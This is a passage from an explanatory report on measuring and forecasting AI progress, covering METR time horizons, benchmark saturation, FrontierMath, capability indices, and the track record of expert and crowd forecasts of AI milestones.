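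The acceleration around 2024 seems real, since both versions of the suite show shorter doubling times for recent models. Its cause affects how far the faster trend can be extrapolated. The LessWrong post *metr time horizons now 10x year* predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, took up a sizable share of developers' spending on computing power. Presumably developers can expand reinforcement learning very quickly only while it is a small part of that spending. November's figure shows no sign of the slowdown yet, though it comes from a different set of tasks.

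### How uncertain is a single horizon?

METR's published confidence intervals are wide. For recent models they often extend a factor of two in either direction, and the interval for Opus 4.6 was wider than that. METR calculates them by drawing random samples of its task families, tasks and attempts, and refitting the curve each time to see how much the horizon changes.

Those intervals don't account for errors in the method itself, and METR found one in March 2026. Its fitting procedure included regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme values, which had made every curve slightly too shallow. This tended to raise the estimated horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR had calculated January's doubling times before it found the error, so they are probably a little too short.

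The mistake led METR to test other choices it could reasonably have made. Opus 4.6 was the most sensitive model, because it was closest to the upper end of the suite:

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 11 h 59 min |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 h |
| Give all models the same slope | about 8 h 20 min |
| Correct for noise in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
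| Use private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Use private tasks only and correct for noise | 5 h 20 min |

Removing the model's failures on short tasks lowered its 50% horizon by three hours, even though this improved its record. Models occasionally fail at trivial tasks, but the formula treats such failures as nearly impossible. A failure that the curve gave a 0.1% chance adds about ten times as large a penalty to the fit as one that it gave a 50% chance. Fitting the curve to these failures therefore makes it shallower, so it predicts more failures on short tasks and more successes on long ones. No task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours, so there is little data to correct the curve at the long end. As a result, the 50% horizon is too high and the 80% horizon is too low. With the short failures removed, Opus 4.6's 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

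METR tried about ten other curves. For recent models, the reasonable ones lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. To compare the curves, METR left out one family of tasks at a time and checked how well each curve predicted the results on the omitted family. The curve with one slope for all models did best. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with 12 measures of accuracy, and the shared slope beat METR's standard method on all but one. So there is a good case that the lower figure of about 8 hours 20 minutes was the better estimate.

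About 15% of the tasks are public, so a model could have seen them in training. Removing them changed most models' 50% horizons by 5–10%, but reduced Opus 4.6's by 40%. Nearly all of that drop came from RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one RE-Bench problem where the previous Opus model had never succeeded. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized the RE-Bench ones. METR thinks the scores are probably genuine and that the episode shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the results. It regards the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty, ahead of any choice about how to fit the curves.

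None of these alternatives is clearly outside the confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, but the lowest figure in the table is almost exactly at the interval's lower end, and nearly all the changes METR tried lower recent 50% horizons. These tests don't support the impression, given by the interval's long upper tail, that the estimate is as likely to be much too low as too high. The difference between 12 hours and 5 hours 20 minutes is just over one doubling, or about four months of progress at the November rate.

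### Errors in the human times

The noise correction in the table deals with errors in METR's task lengths, which come from timing people or from researchers' estimates. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. A task that a researcher put at 20 hours could easily take 5 hours or 80. The longest tasks in the suite are probably shorter than their listed lengths, since a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its length was overestimated, and this would inflate the measured horizons of the best models.

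METR couldn't remove the noise in the task lengths, so it added more, measured how much the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. On average, this suggested cutting Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40%, but METR couldn't rule out a 60% cut or no cut at all. A simpler test, treating every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, reduced recent 50% horizons by only 10–15%. Some models still had horizons above eight hours, so large overestimates of long tasks' lengths can't be the main reason for their high scores.

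Ignoring failed attempts has the opposite effect and makes horizons look too short. If three people try a task, and one finishes in two hours while the others give up after five, METR's method records a two-hour task, although most people would need much longer. The March note listed this problem without solving it. In November, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the LessWrong author ErnestScribbler (2026), took the failures into account, which increased the estimated horizons by 28–47%. That is about as large as METR's correction for noise, so the two errors may partly cancel.

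More broadly, ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time is much more reliable than the horizons. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 up or down, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every horizon is too high by the same factor, the whole line moves up without changing slope. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 changes the date at which the line reaches a given level by a little over four months.

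The slope could still be wrong if METR's more skilled contractors tended to get the harder tasks, because those tasks would then look shorter than they are for a typical expert. This would understate the newest models' horizons more than the older models', so the true doubling time would be shorter than the measured one. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

The check also does not settle which period to extrapolate from, which matters much more. Going from tasks that take a work week to tasks that take a work year requires between five and six doublings. That would take about three years if each doubling took 196 days, but less than a year and a half if each took 89 days.

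### Are equal steps on the chart equal progress?

METR's formula assumes that a tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount, whether the task is short or long. This builds in the idea, suggested by the straight line on METR's chart, that each doubling is the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian dropped the assumption and used item-response theory, a method from standardized testing that estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together. This let them estimate how difficulty for AI rises with human time.

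One analysis found that among tasks that take people between about two and 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly any more difficult for an AI. A model that can do three-minute tasks therefore needs only a little more ability to do 30-minute ones. Going from 30 minutes to five hours is also a tenfold increase, but it requires a much larger gain in ability.

The revised estimates differ most from METR's for older models, from the period of GPT-4, with horizons of two to 15 minutes. Some fall outside METR's original confidence intervals. The methods nearly agree for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted unseen results better than the best METR version on all 12 measures, though the advantage was usually too small to confirm for any single model. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

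They also plotted their models' estimates of each AI's ability without converting them into human time. After rescaling, the estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than their corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore track general ability on its tasks well, even where the hours and minutes on its axis are misleading.

The flat stretch suggests that difficulty may not rise steadily as tasks grow from hours to weeks. If difficulty levels off again, a modest improvement in AI could sharply raise horizons, while a steep rise in difficulty could make real progress look like a stall. METR would need results on many long tasks, with reliable human times, to distinguish these cases from a change in the pace of AI development.

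Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, extends the objection, arguing that no measure of AI capability has equal steps. One degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale, but nobody has a comparable unit for AI ability. On this view, even the claim that AI is improving exponentially depends on the choice of measure. A forecaster can still predict METR's next result, but a steady doubling of the horizon is then weak evidence that anything else, such as the usefulness of AI in research, is growing at a steady rate.

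Cotra, who works at METR, doubts that human time will remain a good measure once tasks last several weeks. Debugging one failing test takes about an hour and can't usefully be divided among several people, but in a month-long software project one person can build the checkout page while another works on the inventory. Many long projects may be collections of shorter tasks, in which case AI agents that reliably handle 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of almost any size by dividing up the work. Cotra doesn't expect this to work completely, because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. A colleague has suggested measuring a task by the calendar time a large team would need. A project that takes one person a year would then count as a much shorter task if a team could finish it in a few weeks.

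## What happens when a benchmark saturates?

Most benchmarks report the share of problems that a model gets right, which can't exceed 100%. As the best models approach the maximum, their scores bunch together until the differences mean little. The benchmark has then saturated, and forecasters who were extrapolating its scores need another metric. The scores can mislead them long before that, because equal gains in percentage points don't reflect equal progress.

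### Why scores follow an S-curve

Suppose a benchmark has a few easy problems, many of medium difficulty and a few very hard ones, and AI improves at a steady pace. At first models can solve only the easy problems, so scores rise slowly. Scores rise quickly once models can solve the medium ones, then slow again when only the hardest remain, so a plot of scores over time is S-shaped.

A straight line fits the scores on a saturating benchmark badly. A line drawn through the early results is too shallow to match the steep rise in the middle, while one drawn through the middle soon passes 100%.

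The usual remedy is to convert each score to log-odds. If *p* is the share of problems a model gets right, its log-odds are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A score of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes +2.2 and 10% becomes −2.2, and the scale has no limit in either direction. If scores follow a logistic curve, the S-shape that METR fits to success rates, steady improvement gives a straight line in log-odds.

On a log-odds scale, small gains at low scores are larger than they look in percentage points. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, admits overlooking that a rise from 2% to 4% is about the same size as one from 10% to 20%. Those two steps are 0.7 and 0.8 in log-odds, while a rise from 10% to 12% is only 0.2.

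### FrontierMath in log-odds

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original mathematics problems, which typically take a specialist several hours and sometimes days. Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research level. On Tiers 1–3, the best models solved about 2% in late 2024 and 41% at the end of 2025. By September 2026, according to Todd, the best score was 94%.

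In log-odds, those scores are −3.9, −0.4 and +2.8. The first interval lasted about 13 months and the second about nine. The pace nearly doubled in percentage points, from 3.0 to 5.9 a month, but rose much less in log-odds, from 0.27 to 0.35 a month. At the end of 2025, a forecaster who extended the percentages in a straight line would have expected 68% by September, while extending the log-odds the same way would have given 89%.

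All three scores are for the same tiers, but the tests differed. The first version of FrontierMath had 180 problems, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a later private set of 290. In November 2025 Epoch AI also began allowing models ten times as many tokens (the units of text they read and write) because models were increasingly running out.

The largest change came in 2026. On May 11, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed on June 12. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 123 corrected problems and five removed ones in Tiers 1–3, together 43% of the original 300. The 41% and 94% scores come from the faulty and corrected versions, respectively.

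The effect on the trend could be large. If models got no credit on the faulty problems, and the corrected ones are about as hard as the rest, the highest possible score on the old version would have been 57%, and a score of 41% would have been 72% of that maximum. The table applies the same adjustment to the 2024 score, though that score came from a smaller set of problems.

| | Late 2024 | End of 2025 | September 2026 |
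|---|---|---|---|
| Reported score | 2% | 41% | 94% |
| Log-odds | −3.9 | −0.4 | +2.8 |
| Score if errors capped the old version at 57% | 3.5% | 72% | 94% |
| Log-odds after this adjustment | −3.3 | +0.9 | +2.8 |

With the adjustment, progress slows from 0.33 to 0.20 a month instead of speeding up. The true trend is probably between the adjusted and unadjusted ones, since some of the errors may not have lowered models' scores. The reported scores show that AI improved greatly on these problems, but not whether it improved faster in 2026 than in 2025.

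The errors may also have misled people about how much of the benchmark models could solve. Before the review, Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on Tiers 1–3 up to 32 times and counted a problem as solved if any run succeeded. The share solved rose from 29% with one run to 46% with 32, and the last doubling added only 1.5 points. At the time, all models together had solved 57% of the problems at least once. Epoch AI concluded that the models of the day could solve less than 70% of the benchmark. Some of the remaining problems were too hard for them, but others may have had no correct answer.

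### The life of a benchmark

MMLU, the 57-subject knowledge test, went through a full cycle in about five years. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these scores:

| Model | Year | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 43.9% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 86.4% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 88.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2025 | 90.2% |

MMLU's questions are multiple-choice with four options, so random guessing gives 25%, and GPT-2 scored only 32.4%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. Leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, and differences that small could be noise. By 2026, AI companies had stopped reporting MMLU scores.

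A cap like this also distorts log-odds, because the formula treats 100% as the highest possible score. GPT-4.1's score is +2.2 in log-odds, but it is 97% of the practical maximum, and 97% corresponds to +3.5. The cap also matters for milestone questions. Metaculus' stronger AGI question requires an average of 90% on MMLU, about three points below the most that an honest test-taker could expect.

OpenAI tried to remove faulty items before releasing SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. The benchmark has 500 tasks in which a model must fix a real problem in open-source software. Programmers screened tasks from the older SWE-bench and rejected those with unclear descriptions or unfair tests. This screening doesn't prevent contamination, in which test items or their solutions leak into a model's training data. The original fixes are public, so a model may have seen them in training.

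FrontierMath's problems are mostly private, but OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to many of them. Epoch AI withheld some of the solutions, which allows a check for contamination. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of those problems and 42% of the 53 whose solutions were withheld. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few withheld problems, a gap would have had to be about 15 points to reach significance.

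On Tier 4, by contrast, models did better on the problems OpenAI couldn't see. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of those and 25% of the ones OpenAI could see. The earlier GPT-5.2 Pro scored 50% and 18%, as Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports. Training on leaked solutions should produce the opposite pattern, so there is little sign that OpenAI's access raised the scores.

Keeping a benchmark's problems secret doesn't stop a model from finding published work that makes them easier. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that the problem's author didn't know about. The preprint made much of the intended work unnecessary, so the problem was easier than its tier suggested.

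Tier 4 appeared in July 2025 and saturated even faster than the easier tiers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the corrected version, which has 43 problems. On a set of about that size, 98% means one mistake. Log-odds are very unstable near a perfect score. On 41 problems, they are +3.7 with one mistake, +3.0 with two, and infinite with none. At FrontierMath's 2026 pace, the difference between one mistake and two equals about two months of progress.

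The leading models again score near zero on the benchmark's successor. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, on a budget of $300 per problem. In the first results, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%) and four other AIs solved none. Because the problems were open, there was no answer key to leak, although the existing literature may contain partial proofs. The four scores of zero are nearly useless to a forecaster, because they don't show which of those models is closest to solving a problem.

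### How an unbounded metric saturates

METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, avoids the 100% limit because there is always a longer task. But METR can only test models on the tasks it has, and in 2026 the best models came close to its 30-hour limit. On May 8, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, it also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR needs plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than a model's time horizon to measure it, and 16 hours was less than one doubling from the limit.

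Saturation makes MMLU scores cluster below the cap. It makes METR's confidence intervals widen, because nothing in the data rules out a very high horizon. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, then about 14.5 hours, to eight hours or 20.

Results can also be sparse below the ceiling. The LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot* points out that leading models' horizons moved through the range of one to four hours in 2025, where METR's suite had only 14 tasks. In March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks that took people one to two hours, yet its 50% horizon was 59 minutes. It had failed all of the roughly six tasks that took two to four hours, which pulled the whole curve down. The post adds that most of the 14 tasks were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning problems. Developers were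 training models on such work anyway, so they could raise their models' horizons without aiming to.

The horizon is derived from a bounded score. A commenter on the post noted that o3 solved about 66% of METR's tasks, GPT-5 70% and Claude Opus 4.5 75%, yet Opus 4.5 had roughly three times the horizon of o3. The post suggested that the logistic formula produces the exponential trend almost automatically. A METR employee replied that other curves give the same trend. The employee thought the trend arises because the suite covers task lengths fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale and raw scores rise at a roughly constant rate, so solving a few more tasks doubles the horizon each time.

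That explanation answers the complaint about the formula, but it also shows why the metric saturates. Once a model has solved nearly every task, too few remain for another doubling, so the raw score must level off even if the model keeps improving.

METR can extend the range with longer tasks, but timing people on them is expensive. It pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee estimates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Three attempts would cost at least $24,000, and METR's method uses only the successful ones. Recruitment and task design may be bigger obstacles than money. Many experienced programmers would have to leave their jobs to spend a month on a test, and someone has to design a self-contained task of that length with an automatic check of the result.

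The extra range doesn't last long. Going from 30-hour tasks to 160-hour tasks covers about 2.4 doublings, which is around 17 months of progress at the original seven-month doubling time, but less than nine at November's 3.6 months. Each further doubling of task length adds no more time than the one before, but it doubles the cost of timing a person on the longest tasks.

METR released its new suite more than six months after the warning. At the November pace, horizons would have more than tripled over that period, but the trend had no reliable new readings at its upper end.

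### Joining benchmarks on one scale

Instead of making one benchmark last forever, researchers can join old and new ones together, using models that have taken both. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind Epoch AI's capability index. Their equation is:

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(*α_b*(*C_m* − *D_b*))

Here *C_m* is the capability of model *m*, *D_b* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and σ is the logistic function from METR's formula. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope *α_b* is how quickly scores rise with capability, and it depends on how widely the benchmark's problems vary in difficulty. Ho and colleagues estimate difficulty from the scores themselves, so their method doesn't require a person to spend 160 hours on a task to measure how hard it is.

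In an invented example of this joining, the easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, so a model's capability is the log-odds of its score on that benchmark.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (oldest) | 50% | not tested | 0 |
| B | 73% | 12% | 1 |
| C | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| D (newest) | not tested | 88% | 3 |

Models B and C took both tests. C scored 50% on the hard one, so that test's difficulty equals C's capability, which is 2. Between B and C, capability rises by 1 while log-odds on the hard test rise by 2, from −2 to 0, so the slope is 2. Model D has log-odds of +2 on the hard test, and dividing by the slope puts D one unit above the test's difficulty, at 3. This places A and D on the same scale even though they never took the same test.

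The estimate for D also depends heavily on the shared models. If only C had been run on both tests, nobody could have worked out the slope, and an analyst who assumed it was 1 would have put D at 4 instead of 3. Even with two shared models, D would come out at 3.3 if B had scored 18% on the hard test instead of 12%.

Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, choosing values that made the squared prediction errors small. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because these do little to link the benchmarks. The data alone can't determine the scale's zero point or unit size. For example, if every capability and difficulty rose by the same amount, the predicted scores would stay the same. Ho and colleagues set both by giving WinoGrande, a large set of Winograd-style sentences, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

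On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, about half the gap between them. Capabilities rose in a roughly straight line over time, even though the fit uses no release dates. They also matched METR's time horizons quite well. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models that had both, and checked it on the rest. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation in log horizons, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data.

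Agreement between two metrics is encouraging, but the index reduces each model to one number. Claude models did better than the equation predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did the opposite. Which model ranks first can therefore depend on which benchmarks are counted. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra an overall score of 166 on Epoch AI's published version of the index, which uses larger numbers, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On software benchmarks alone, Fable leads by 167 to 164. Someone worried about the automation of AI research would probably care more about the software score.

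The scale is also least certain at the top, the part forecasters extrapolate from. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so most scores sit on the flat lower part of the S-curve and do little to locate its middle. Ho and colleagues think their method therefore makes those benchmarks look somewhat harder than they are. The index can also saturate. If the best models mastered all of its benchmarks, it couldn't measure further progress until someone wrote a harder test.

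### How strong are the links?

Joining old and new measurements works only if the link between them is accurate. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, set out to forecast AI milestones but concluded that the public record was too weak, and audited it instead. The audit covers 62 AI systems up to August 12, 2026.

Costa compared the first two versions of METR's suite by fitting a line to the logarithm of each model's new horizon against the logarithm of its old one, using the seven models in the record with horizons on both. A slope of 1 would mean that the new suite multiplied every horizon by the same factor, leaving the doubling time unchanged. The fitted slope was 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390.

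This means one doubling on the old suite counts as about 1.2 doublings on the new one. That alone would shorten METR's doubling time for models since 2023 from 165 days to 137, close to the 131 days METR reported. The change of scale would therefore account for most of the apparent speed-up between the two versions. The slope doesn't show which suite is more accurate, but the new one has more long tasks, so the shorter doubling time may still be the better estimate.

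Seven models are too few to estimate the slope precisely. At the ends of the confidence interval, the 165-day doubling time becomes 162 or 119 days. Going from a work week to a work year, which is five and a half doublings, would take about 2.4 years at the slower rate and 1.8 at the faster. Costa calculates that with seven models, a change of scale must be about 25% or larger to have an 80% chance of being detected. Detecting a 10% change would require 31 shared models for the METR suites, and 23 for MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro.

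In a comparison of six models' scores on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, the slope is 0.976 in log-odds and 1.312 in plain percentages. The two tests therefore seem to have nearly the same scale in log-odds, which fits the case for using log-odds. But six models are weak support, and Costa cautions that the tests differ in content as well as difficulty.

The capability index has more data. Its 38 benchmarks average 35 scores each, more than the 23 to 31 shared models in Costa's calculation. But two benchmarks rarely have scores for all the same models, and the newest benchmarks have the fewest scores.

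Costa also found that the evidence comes from few sources. In the record, 52 of the 71 quantitative results (73%) came from METR's second suite. This figure probably overstates METR's dominance, because Costa chose the systems for a particular analysis and the 52 results seem to be two horizons, at 50% and 80%, for each of 26 models. Counting each model once would lower METR's share to 58%. Even then, a flaw in one set of tasks could affect most of the record, so a second research group measuring the same models on its own tasks would be more useful than another 26 results from METR.

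The weak links are easier to fix than the shortage of long tasks, because fixing them requires running more models, not hiring more people. Costa recommends that whoever replaces a benchmark plan to run models from several developers on both the old benchmark and the new one. A group of models with scores spread across the old test's whole range can reveal a change of scale that a larger group with scores near the top would miss.

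## How accurate have milestone forecasts been?

The longest record of milestone forecasts comes from AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. A few of the milestones have now happened, some decades before the researchers expected, while other milestones are overdue.

### The researcher surveys

AI Impacts surveys people who have recently published at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) covers the 2016 round, in which 352 of the 1,634 authors contacted responded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) covers the 2023 round, which expanded from two publication venues to six, offered $50 for taking part and had 2,778 respondents, a response rate of 15%. The 2022 and 2024 rounds had 738 and 1,580 respondents, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according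 to 1,580 researchers*. AI Impacts ran the 2024 round in December and published the results in 2026.

The surveys ask when a task will be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. Half of the respondents name the years by which they would give a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The other half give the chance that the task will be feasible within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The researchers fit a curve to each person's three answers, average the curves and report the year in which the average reaches 50%. That year is the median forecast in this table:

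| Milestone | Survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at new levels of the game Angry Birds | 2016 | 2019 | Not by 2019 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2016 | 2020 | 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing store employee | 2016 | 2022 | Not by 2023 |
| Write a high-school history essay that would get high grades | 2016 | 2026 | About 2023 |
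| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2016 | 2050 | By 2026 |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 2023 | 2050 | 2026 |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 2024 | 2054 | 2026 |

Nobody officially settles these milestones, so the outcomes involve some judgment. The poker date is for Pluribus, a program that beat leading professionals, and the essay date is for GPT-4. The Putnam date is the latest plausible one, because by 2026 AI was solving research problems much harder than anything in the contest. In 2023, Grace and colleagues still listed laundry folding among the tasks that would need substantial progress in robotics.

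In these examples, researchers expected physical skills too early and writing and mathematics too late. The rows aren't a random sample, though, so they can't show the average error across all the milestones in the surveys.

### The open problem in mathematics

The 2023 survey asked researchers when AI would be able to take a list of "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics", such as the Millennium Prize problems, and "solve one without more input from humans". The Millennium Prize problems are seven questions, each with a million-dollar prize, and six were still open at the time. The median answer was 27 years, or 2050. Todd reports that by December 2024 the median for a problem of this kind had moved later, to about 2054. AI reached the milestone less than two years after the December 2024 forecast.

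Several results from 2026 could count as the first success. In mid-May, OpenAI announced that its model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026) notes that Erdős had offered $500 for a solution. The problem was long-standing but less famous than the survey's examples. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

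On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found it with the company's AI, Claude, and a computer checked every step. By Alpöge's account, Claude did most of the work near the end, but Alpöge guided the approach. A strict judge might rule that this proof had "more input from humans" and count one of OpenAI's results instead. Either result puts the milestone in 2026, 28 years before the survey's median forecast. The miss is slightly larger under the survey's definition, because a task becomes feasible up to a year before a lab does it.

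Todd was no better at predicting this, giving it a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. For an event that happens, a 7% forecast has a Brier score of 0.86, where 1 is the worst possible. Todd had expected slower growth in FrontierMath scores and a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people who predicted the result. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

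The median forecast doesn't show how much experts disagreed. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of the LEAP expert panel in which a quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less. Some experts were much less surprised by what happened in 2026 than the median suggests.

### How phrasing moves the answer

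Survey dates can also move by decades when only the wording changes. The AI Impacts surveys ask about human-level AI in two ways. "High-level machine intelligence" means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" means that machines could do the same for every occupation. These are the years by which each survey gave a 50% chance:

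| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet in 2023, respondents gave a date for occupations that was 69 years later than their date for tasks. If they understood both questions as written, at least one of the dates must be wrong by decades, however AI develops.

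Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest some possible explanations. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of obstacles. Some may also have pictured employers replacing their staff, although the question was only about whether machines could do the work.

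Forecasts also depend on whether the question asks for a year or a probability. In 2023, people who named the year for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence put it 17 years away on average, while those who gave probabilities for fixed periods put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 gives the two groups equal weight because nobody knows which way of asking is more accurate. The 17-year gap between them is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined forecast between 2022 and 2023. That shift still seems real, since both surveys mixed the two formats, and even the 34 years from the group that gave probabilities in 2023 is shorter than the 2022 combined forecast of 37 years.

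Survey results also depend on how researchers analyse the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that researchers have to decide what kind of curve to fit to each person's answers and how to combine the curves. The choice between median and mean can also matter a lot. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey that Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013, in which the median year given for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2040, but the mean was 2081 because a few people named very distant years. The survey's definition of human-level AI was also easier to meet than the AI Impacts one, since a machine only had to do most human professions as well as a typical person. The median of 2040 therefore doesn't show that experts had become more pessimistic by 2016.

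Forecasts also depend on who answers. In 2016, respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, compared with 74 for those who had studied in North America. The difference was much smaller in the 2023 survey, where the group who had studied in Asia gave a forecast 11 years earlier than everyone else's. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely as the average to respond in 2023. They may know more about unreleased systems, though Grace and colleagues found no sign that differences in who responded had much effect on the results.

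### What a moving median shows

Metaculus forecasters can revise their answers at any time, so the site records how expectations change. Around 2021, the median date for its stronger AGI question, which includes building a model Ferrari, was near the middle of the century. By November 2026 it was April 2030. These dates are about 20 years apart, so at least one must be badly wrong, but the change alone doesn't show which. Metaculus also made the criteria slightly easier between the two forecasts.

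A median forecast can also move without anyone having made a mistake. Suppose an event has a 7% chance of happening each year, and forecasters know this. The median wait is a little under ten years. If a year passes without the event, the median wait is the same, so the median date moves one year later. The forecasts are correct throughout, even though a date that stays about ten years away for a long time looks like a failed forecast.

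If a milestone hasn't been reached, the passage of time alone pushes its median forecast date later, so a long run of revisions toward earlier dates needs another explanation. Forecasters who make full use of the evidence shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. If their revisions keep going the same way, they were probably reacting too slowly. That is a reasonable reading of the AGI forecasts, but the latest revisions may still have overshot.

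On Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), the crowd revised its forecast in the other direction. The question is about Millennium problems and is stricter than the survey's because a peer-reviewed journal has to publish the proof.

| Date | Median forecast | Chance before 2030 | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | December 2033 | 39.3% | 14 |
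| August 2025 | August 2035 | 26.8% | 18 |
| June 2026 | December 2035 | 26.5% | 17 |

Passing time explains only part of the drop in 2025. If the yearly chance had stayed constant, the January forecast of 39.3% would have fallen to about 36% by August. The rest of the drop came around the time OpenAI's and Google's systems reached the gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad. With so few forecasters, a handful of newcomers could have caused that further drop.

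The 2026 proofs won't settle this question until a journal accepts one that the AI produced independently, and Todd expected that validating the Navier–Stokes result could take several years. If the question resolves YES before 2030, the crowd's forecast will have been less accurate in June 2026 (a Brier score of 0.54) than in January 2025 (0.37), despite 17 more months of evidence.

### Predictions by company leaders

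Leaders of AI companies tend to make the opposite mistake. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions and had settled five by September 2026. It graded four as missed:

- Geoffrey Hinton, the AI researcher, said in 2016 that AI would outperform radiologists within five years;
- Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025;
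- Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025;
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in 2025.

One hit in five is a poor record, but it is weak evidence of how good these forecasters are. The site picks the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than average. It also graded Hinton partly on the number of radiologists, which rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023, although Hinton's forecast was about how well AI would perform. The one hit was Eliezer Yudkowsky's side of the Olympiad bet, but Yudkowsky had put the chance of gold at 16%, meaning it probably wouldn't happen. Because AI did win gold, that forecast has a Brier score of 0.71, much worse than the 0.25 for answering 50%.

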